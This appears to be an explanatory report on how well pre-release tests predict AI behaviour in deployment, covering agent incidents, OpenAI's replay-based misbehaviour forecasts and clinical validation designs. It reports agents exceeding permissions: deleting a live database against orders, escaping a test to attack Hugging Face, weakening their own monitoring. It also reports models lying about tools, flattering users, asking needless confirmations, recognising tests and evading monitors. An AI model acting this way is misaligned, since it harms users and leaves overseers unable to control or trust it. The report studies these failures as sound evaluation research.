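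In 2025 Anthropic let an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in a chat program, while people from Andon Labs, a testing company, filled the shelves. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation of a similar business. In the 2025 paper on Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

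The real shop lost money. Claudius did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Staff also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius said it would end the employee discount codes, but it offered them again within days. For part of two days it also presented itself as human and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer.

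Anthropic blamed the model's training to be helpful, its poor memory and a lack of suitable tools. A simulation with more stubborn and dishonest customers might have exposed the problem with helpfulness. An afternoon of testing by a few colleagues might also have exposed it, since Anthropic's staff started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Claudius used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most helpful changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened shops in New York and London.

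Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which probably helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The new agent used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

A forecast of further losses based on the first phase would have been wrong within months. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and the staff were growing tired of asking for discounts. Claudius was still easy to fool. A member of staff persuaded it that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to the job. Anthropic later invited journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* to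 try the system, and they also found ways to get free goods. An owner could reasonably have used these results to forecast a profit only if the customers were honest.

### Agents with too much access

Replit sells an agent that builds software from ordinary written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

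Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never be possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode that let users plan changes without the agent making any. The agent had ignored an instruction, but these changes suggest that the main cause was excess permissions, without which it could not have done serious damage.

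Replit could have tested this before launch by giving the agent a copy of a live database, telling it to change nothing and then introducing a fault for it to fix. Even after 100 runs without a deletion, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 3%, so an instruction would still have been weak protection for valuable data. A simpler test would be to order the agent to delete the copy and see whether the software stops it.

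In a more serious case in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR's investigation that August found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and restricted internet access, according to EconoTimes.

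This was a test, not a deployment, but the agents' actions affected another company. OpenAI's assumption that the agents could not get out was also a prediction, which it could have checked beforehand by asking a security team, or a smaller number of agents, to try to reach outside systems and one another. EconoTimes also reports a later incident in which two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent that can edit its own monitoring has too much access, as does one that can delete a live database.

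### Drive-through orders and customer service

McDonald's had useful evidence early on from an AI system that took spoken orders at ten drive-through restaurants in Chicago. In 2021 its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that the system was about 85% accurate and that staff had to help with about a fifth of orders. He also warned that it was a big leap from ten restaurants to 14,000, with their many menus, dialects and kinds of weather.

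McDonald's worked with IBM and extended the trial to more than 100 restaurants, but ended it in summer 2024. By then customers had posted videos of absurd orders, such as ice cream with bacon. Journalists blamed difficulty with accents and dialects, though McDonald's did not publish a full explanation or a final error rate.

The early figure was already cause for concern. If a restaurant takes 500 drive-through orders a day and 15% are wrong, staff have to correct 75 orders, or customers drive away with the wrong food. McDonald's could have tested whether accuracy would hold elsewhere by choosing the first ten restaurants for their variety of accents and menus. The company did eventually find out from the larger trial, and it stopped before putting the system into thousands of restaurants.

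Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported much better early results. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time staff, and that customers were as satisfied as with human agents. It also said that customers solved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

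In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept its AI assistant, though many reports treated the change as the assistant's failure, and said later that year that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff. The early forecast of how much work the assistant could do was therefore largely accurate, but the claim about quality was not accurate for customer service as a whole.

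Klarna has not published enough to show exactly what went wrong. Average satisfaction may have been high because most enquiries were simple. If 90% of customers have simple problems and 85% of them are satisfied, overall satisfaction is 80% when only 35% of customers with difficult problems are satisfied. Klarna could have tested for this by randomly assigning similar enquiries to the assistant or a person, and reporting the results for difficult ones separately.

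### Which causes will better models remove?

Most of these failures had more than one cause, so the same case can appear in several rows.

| Cause | Example | A test that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | McDonald's system misheard orders | Try it at restaurants with very different accents and menus |
| Excess permissions | Replit's agent could delete live data | Order the agent to take the forbidden action on a copy |
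| Missing information | Claudius set prices without checking costs | Give it only the information it will have in daily use |
| Hostile or odd users | Staff talked Claudius into discounts | Reward people for cheating it |
| Poor recovery from errors | Replit's agent wrongly said the data was lost | Start it in a situation where something has already gone wrong |

Newer models have the clearest effect on the first cause. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so quickly because better models and tools produce better work. A better model may also look up missing information itself, but only if it has access to it. In Anthropic's shop, a simple fix was to show Claudius what each item had cost.

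A more capable agent can do more harm with the same excess permissions. A buyer who plans to upgrade the model every few months should therefore use the surrounding software to limit what the agent can do. Otherwise, after each upgrade, the buyer has to test again whether the agent will follow its instructions.

Poor recovery can also affect an agent that is good at the task. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents two hours to make a server run a language model faster. Some found good settings but did not keep them, and left the server in a worse state. This was the main reason three versions of Claude Opus scored well below Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scoring each agent on its best settings narrowed the gap with a simple automated search in one scenario but did not close it. In another scenario, the agents never found settings good enough to match the search. A program that saved the best working version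 would have preserved the good settings agents found, but would not have helped them find better ones.

Besides keeping agents' runs short, many companies have people check the results. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents' work. Benchmarks that test agents without supervision can therefore underestimate what such companies will achieve.

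### What postmortems leave out

Agents' failures, like exaggerated marketing claims, get more publicity than successes, so public accounts over-represent them. The number of attempts is also usually unknown, and without it, it is hard to estimate the risk from a failure. One deletion in 1,000 sessions would be a good reason to avoid a product, but a company with good backups might accept one in ten million. Nobody has published the rate for Replit's agent.

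Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their failures, so published cases may undercount them, even though those cases make the typical agent look worse than it is. Estimates of how many organisations use agents don't help much either. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) notes that reported figures for agents' readiness for production range from 11% to 57.3%, depending on the survey.

Vendors' success stories have the same weakness. Anthropic says that Stripe, a payments company, used Claude Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, and that the work would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The story would be more useful to a buyer with a similar job if Anthropic had also said how many other large changes Stripe tried, and how much work Stripe's engineers did afterwards to check the result.

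*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews trials and independent tests in software engineering, clinical documentation and clinical decision support, and finds that results often fall short of expectations. Controlled trials avoid the bias of judging agents by famous stories, but researchers still choose which products to test, and a newer model is often on sale by the time they publish.

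## Can safety tests forecast how a model will misbehave after release?

Developers also test whether a new language model will misbehave, for example by helping with a crime or lying about work it has not done. A good result amounts to a prediction that the model will rarely do these things after release. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Tests can also miss a fault simply because nobody checked for it.

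### An update that flattered people

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

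OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the sycophantic update. Scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

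The trial with users came closest to real use, but its results were still misleading. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people may well like an answer because it agrees with them. The update had also added such ratings to the model's training. Measuring approval is a poor way to check a model that has learned to seek it, because answers that agree with users to please them raise the score.

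OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let worrying behaviour block a release even when other results looked good. Those tests should catch sycophancy next time, but not faults that nobody has thought of yet. To find those faults, a developer needs to see how the new model handles ordinary requests.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts with a method that does this, deployment simulation. It has five steps.

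1. The developer picks random messages from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
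5. After release, the same grader reads real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a rent dispute. The simulation keeps all three questions and the first two answers, and GPT-5.4 writes a new third answer, which the user never sees.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It leaves out business customers, people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and chats with attached files. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Flattery is not on the list, but reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence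 are.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the team committed to them before seeing the results. The team registered one set publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

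### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual hard prompts did, but the comparison covers only 13 cases of harmful content over three releases. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven.

The simulation's lead over the hard prompts comes partly from extremist content, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

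Forecasters can do much less work by assuming that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation showed no overall advantage over this assumption (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 is the usual sign of a real difference). Some examples, given in cases per 100,000 replies, show why.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
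|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The real rate tripled. Across the 20 categories, the median error was a factor of about 1.5, both for the simulation and for assuming no change. The largest error from assuming no change was a factor of about five.

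Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way, so simply reusing an older model's rates can also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

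The simulation did better on large changes. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. A developer could investigate when the simulation predicts a large rise, but the forecast for calculator hacking shows that a large predicted fall does not justify less scrutiny.

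### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't run the model exactly as the product does, or because people ask for different things after release. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by repeating the simulation of GPT-5.4 with openings from real conversations people had with it. Because these openings are of the same kind as those in real use, any difference between the simulated and real rates of misbehavior must come from how the simulation runs the model or from chance. The rest of the forecast's error comes from the change in conversations.

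Suppose the forecast is 8 cases per 100,000, the second simulation gives 10 and the real rate is 30. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 10/8, or 1.25, and the imperfect imitation for a factor of 30/10, or 3. Multiplied together, they make the forecast too low by a factor of 3.75. In other cases, one error can make the forecast too high and the other too low, so that they partly cancel.

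In the real data, flaws in the imitation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this.

Changes in conversations mattered less but were not negligible. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues had drawn openings from a long period, and now think the most recent conversations might work better. However, some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions, so it is uncertain how much came from changes in conversations.

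A developer can measure the imitation error before release by simulating the current model, whose real rates it knows. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reported the results in the system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the newer model's safety tests. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance, so the imitation was still imperfect.

OpenAI also simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and compared the two simulations. If the imitation distorts both models equally, the distortion cancels out. In the earlier study, this approach would have improved the forecast for harassment. The simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Taking 3% off GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives about 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For non-violent crime, however, the same correction would have made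 the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness could make any safety test misleading, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave in use. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating | Real conversations | Simulated deployment |
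|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 99.99% | 100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| The model's reasoning concerns how someone will grade or monitor it | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.12% | 0.076% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the wishes of users or developers. The separate copy also correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary coding and mathematics tests as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

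A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge. The copy recognised 99.9% of transcripts from a mathematics competition as tests, but GPT-5.2 mentioned grading in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of them. Recognising a maths exam probably does little harm anyway, but a model might change its answer if it knows its honesty is being tested.

The 26.8% rate for scheming tests is also a poor guide to any particular test. It combines 15 sets of tasks, and well over half of the transcripts come from one set, about sabotaging safety work, where the rate was 44%. Only one other set had a rate above 5%, and eight had no cases. A developer could therefore look for the features of a test that reveal that it is a test and remove them.

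A model's awareness that it is being tested can increase during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run at OpenAI in which it rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in the run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

A good score can be weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of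 misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

Awareness of being tested might also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade internet access more clearly. Other language models were simulating everything outside the exercise, and that possibility often came up in Astra's reasoning. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute does not yet know whether this was the case.

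### Agents and imitation tools

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased model with access to live systems could delete files or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed another model a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked it to judge which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5% when the simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

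They had improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so 49.5% may be somewhat flattering. In later simulations, with newer models and a newer judge, the rate was 42% for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for Astra.

OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 would more often take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission. The company reports that it found increases of a similar size when it monitored real use by its own staff. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has not published the individual rates. Some of the replayed sessions also came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6, so the simulation didn't rely only on conversations with the old model.

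In the forecast, Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its lower count, but a model can also notice a test without writing it down. The awareness rate in the original sessions is only a rough comparison, because several models produced those sessions.

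### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered it by offering free use of older OpenAI models to people who agreed to share their chats. Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

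On average, forecasts based on WildChat conversations are surprisingly accurate given that the conversations are two or three years old, but some are very poor. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, and found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so there is little chance to observe such behaviour in it.

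Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When it was hidden from the grader, forecasts of dishonest and other misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 4.0, up from 3.6, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. They had each model answer 10,000 prompts and recorded what GPT-5.4 classified as misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

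This extends the method to other companies' models but doesn't replicate the result, because Petri is another test rather than a measure of real use. To check the forecasts for those models, their developers would have to measure what happens in their own users' conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public data predict their own models' behaviour. The judge was also an OpenAI model. Replacing it barely changed the order, but the replacement came from OpenAI too.

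### What replayed conversations leave out

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably go undetected. Tests with deliberately dangerous prompts are therefore still needed, even though they are worse at predicting how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

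The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is also hard to judge. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about three times in 100,000, but this assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but the behaviour was unusually common in that model.

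Old conversations also contain only what people asked of an older model. If a new model can manage someone's bank account, few of those conversations will include requests to do that. The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies usually came from its predecessor. If the new model would gradually lead a user into a delusion over 30 messages, the simulation may not show it, because the model never builds on its own replies. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several replies, but their 20 categories mostly cover faults that a grader can see in a single reply.

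Grading may become the most serious weakness of safety tests, because for many kinds of dishonesty the grader reads the model's written reasoning to find out what it intended. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the simulation study, told Transformer that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

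Comparing the forecast with real use would not expose this problem. If a model lies in 200 of every 100,000 replies but its reasoning reveals only half of those lies, the grader will find about 100 both before and after release. The forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. Some of the fall in Astra's serious flags could have the same cause, since the monitor relied on Astra's reasoning.

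New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to grade. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the monitor recognised almost all of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious. OpenAI then removed each known category from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour. The monitor still flagged most of the serious cases, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. People mainly review the cases with the highest ratings, so they might have missed the others.

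OpenAI also chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions, held the data and published the results. It registered its forecasts publicly, which made them harder to change unnoticed, and it disclosed two mistakes that had favoured its method. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption that rates wouldn't change look less accurate than it was. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements, because the conversations are private.

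A developer can also become unable to check its own forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI published the rates of misbehavior it expected, including harassment in about 0.056% of replies, and warned that the estimates were sometimes badly biased. It then changed its simulation software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

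## Which evaluation designs predict deployment better?

OpenAI's simulations replay old conversations through a new model. Hospitals and companies can do something similar with their own records, then run slower and more expensive tests of how people use a system and whether it helps them.

### A test on the buyer's own past cases

In the cheapest design, the buyer takes consecutive recent cases of its own and removes anything staff learned after the point when the system would have made its prediction. It then runs the finished system on the remaining information and compares the outputs with what happened. The result reflects the buyer's own base rate, mix of cases and way of recording data. It also avoids the winner's curse if the buyer did not use the same cases to choose the system. If the records are in good order, the work may take only a few weeks.

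A good test result can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. One British model predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers built it on data from 66,705 people, then tested it on the records of 8,239 others in London. The AUROC was 0.77, and the predicted risks closely matched the real ones. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, write that the model now needs another test to check that it is still reliable after the introduction of vaccines.

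Past records also reflect the judgement of the clinicians who treated the patients, and a larger sample does not remove that influence. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, seems to have relied partly on doctors' orders. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises hospitals to find out how each input is produced and to test a model at the stage of care where they intend to use it.

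Records also don't show what would have happened if staff had followed the system's advice. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation as a partial substitute. This method uses cases handled in the old way to estimate the results of a new way of deciding. Suppose a model would have recommended early antibiotics for 200 past patients, 120 of whom got them. Researchers can compare those 120 with the other 80, after adjusting for how ill each patient was. The estimate will be wrong if doctors chose the 120 for a reason not in the records.

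### How many cases does a local test need?

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew repeated samples from a large dataset to see how sample size affects the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least 100 positive cases, and ideally 200 or more. If 4% of cases are positive, an evaluation needs 2,500 cases to include 100 positives and 5,000 to include 200.

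Suppose a system flags 80 of the 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of the 2,400 negative ones. The table shows how precise the results would be.

| Measure | Result | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% (80 of 100) | 72% to 88% |
| PPV | 25% (80 of 320) | 20% to 30% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

This test could detect a drop in performance as large as the one for Epic's first sepsis model, but it could not distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.77.

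Riley and colleagues consider the rule of 100 only a starting point. They calculate the sample size from how narrow the confidence intervals need to be. For the covid-19 model, they expected 43% of patients to deteriorate, and measuring the AUROC to within about 0.05 would take 347 patients. They also wanted a precise estimate of the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out as widely as the real ones and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. That would take 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate.

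Their simulations ran 100 tests of each size on a model assumed to be perfectly calibrated. With 233 patients, about 100 of whom deteriorated, the observed risk at a given predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between tests, compared with 5 to 15 points with 949 patients. A hospital that acts on the risk figures themselves therefore needs a larger test than a hospital that only wants to know whether the model ranks patients well.

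The number needed depends on the model and its patients, so 408 is not a new rule of thumb. Riley and colleagues provide free software that does the calculation in one line of code. They also advise allowing for incomplete records. If 5% of patients will have missing data, the covid-19 test needs 999 people instead of 949.

### A silent trial

A silent trial can expose a broken connection or an input that arrives late, because the system has to work with whatever data the hospital's computers send. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a live record system, notes that a silent trial can also reveal a badly chosen test population. For example, developers may have left out everyone who went home within 24 hours, but a live system can't do that because nobody knows on arrival which patients those will be.

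Kwong and colleagues ran their first silent trial of the kidney model from August to December 2020. When the model failed, they suspected this was partly because the new patients were younger and a higher share of their obstructions were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.51. The file format mattered far more. Without live data to experiment on, the team could have spent months correcting for age.

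The silent trial's 523 kidney images came from 150 patients, only 45 of whom had an obstruction, and images of the same patient are not independent cases. The second trial had 28 patients with an obstruction. The final AUROC of 0.91 is therefore less certain than one would expect from the number of images.

A silent trial also can't show how clinicians would react to the model's outputs, because they never see them. In the second trial, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. With 75 obstructed kidneys among 711, about 73 flags would be right and 293 wrong, for a PPV of 20%. Surgeons might start to ignore a tool whose flags are wrong four times out of five, or they might welcome one that safely spares about half of the healthy infants further tests.

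Few silent trials examine this, even indirectly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had found, and they reported relatively little about how staff would work with the system. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance for such trials. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University.

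According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American ethics boards can usually give silent trials a faster review, though they must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device. Collecting enough cases often takes longer than getting approval. A ward with 50 patients a week and a base rate of 4% sees two positive cases a week, so it needs almost a year to reach 100.

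### Tests with real users

Researchers can study how people handle a system's outputs, without putting anyone at risk, by giving realistic tasks to people like the eventual users and randomly assigning some of them to use the system. They then don't have to assume that users will give the system the necessary information and recognise a good answer. Bean and colleagues used this design to test medical chatbots.

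*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the assumptions behind a test into those about the task and those about the outcome. A task assumption might be that a patient will describe every symptom in one clear message, and an outcome assumption might be that a correct answer leads to better health. A test with users can check the first in a few weeks, but not the second, because the participants are not ill and nobody follows them for long enough. The longer version, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), adds that no benchmark, however well designed, can settle whether a convenient measure tracks the real outcome.

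Participants also know they are in a study, have no previous habits with the tool, and usually use it only once or twice. People who misuse an assistant on the first day may get good results from it after a month, and good early results can worsen if people stop checking its work.

### Staged release with a comparison group

In a staged release, an organisation introduces a system at a few sites first and records the same outcomes there and at the sites still waiting for it. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, did this with a system that warns of deteriorating patients, introducing it at 19 hospitals in Northern California, one after another, between August 2016 and February 2019. At the hospitals still waiting, researchers worked out which patients would have set off an alert. They compared 15,487 stays that crossed the alert threshold at hospitals with the system against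 28,462 at hospitals without it. Patients at hospitals with the system were less likely to die within 30 days of crossing the threshold.

The comparison group removes much of the error caused by improvements that would have happened anyway. But the order in which hospitals started was not random, and those that went first may have been better organised or keener. Keenness is much harder for researchers to adjust for than how ill the patients were.

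Kaiser's result also depended on more than the software. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how specially trained nurses watch the alerts remotely around the clock, read the patient's chart and then call the hospital's emergency nurses. By 2020 the programme covered 21 hospitals and handled about 16,000 alerts a year, about two per hospital per day. A hospital that bought a similar model but sent the alerts straight to busy ward nurses would have little reason to expect the same fall in deaths.

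*DEPLOYR* suggests a cheaper comparison, a regression discontinuity design, for systems that raise an alert only above a certain risk. If the threshold is 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly alike, but only those at 21% trigger an alert, so comparing their outcomes gives an estimate of the alert's effect. The design needs no separate comparison sites, but it estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, who are probably not the ones with the most to gain.

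Many pilots have no comparison group and recruit volunteers, which tends to inflate their results. Suppose a company has 100 doctors, and an AI scribe would save 30 minutes a day for each of the 20 who like new technology and five minutes for each of the other 80. A pilot with only those 20 would suggest a saving of 30 minutes per doctor, but the average across the company would be 10 minutes.

### Randomised trials

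When access to an AI system is assigned at random, the groups with and without it differ only by chance in skill, enthusiasm and other traits. The simplest design randomizes individuals, as in the UCLA Health trial of AI scribes reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which used a method that kept the groups similar in burnout, clinic days and time spent on notes. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the average time to write a note fell by 41 seconds among doctors with the Nabla scribe and by 18 seconds in the comparison group. A before-and-after comparison of Nabla users alone would have put the scribe's effect at 41 seconds instead of about 23.

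Assigning people individually works less well when they influence one another. A nurse who learns from a system's alerts may start to notice the same warning signs in patients assigned to ordinary care, which makes the system look less useful than it is. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole wards or hospitals, but they then need many more patients.

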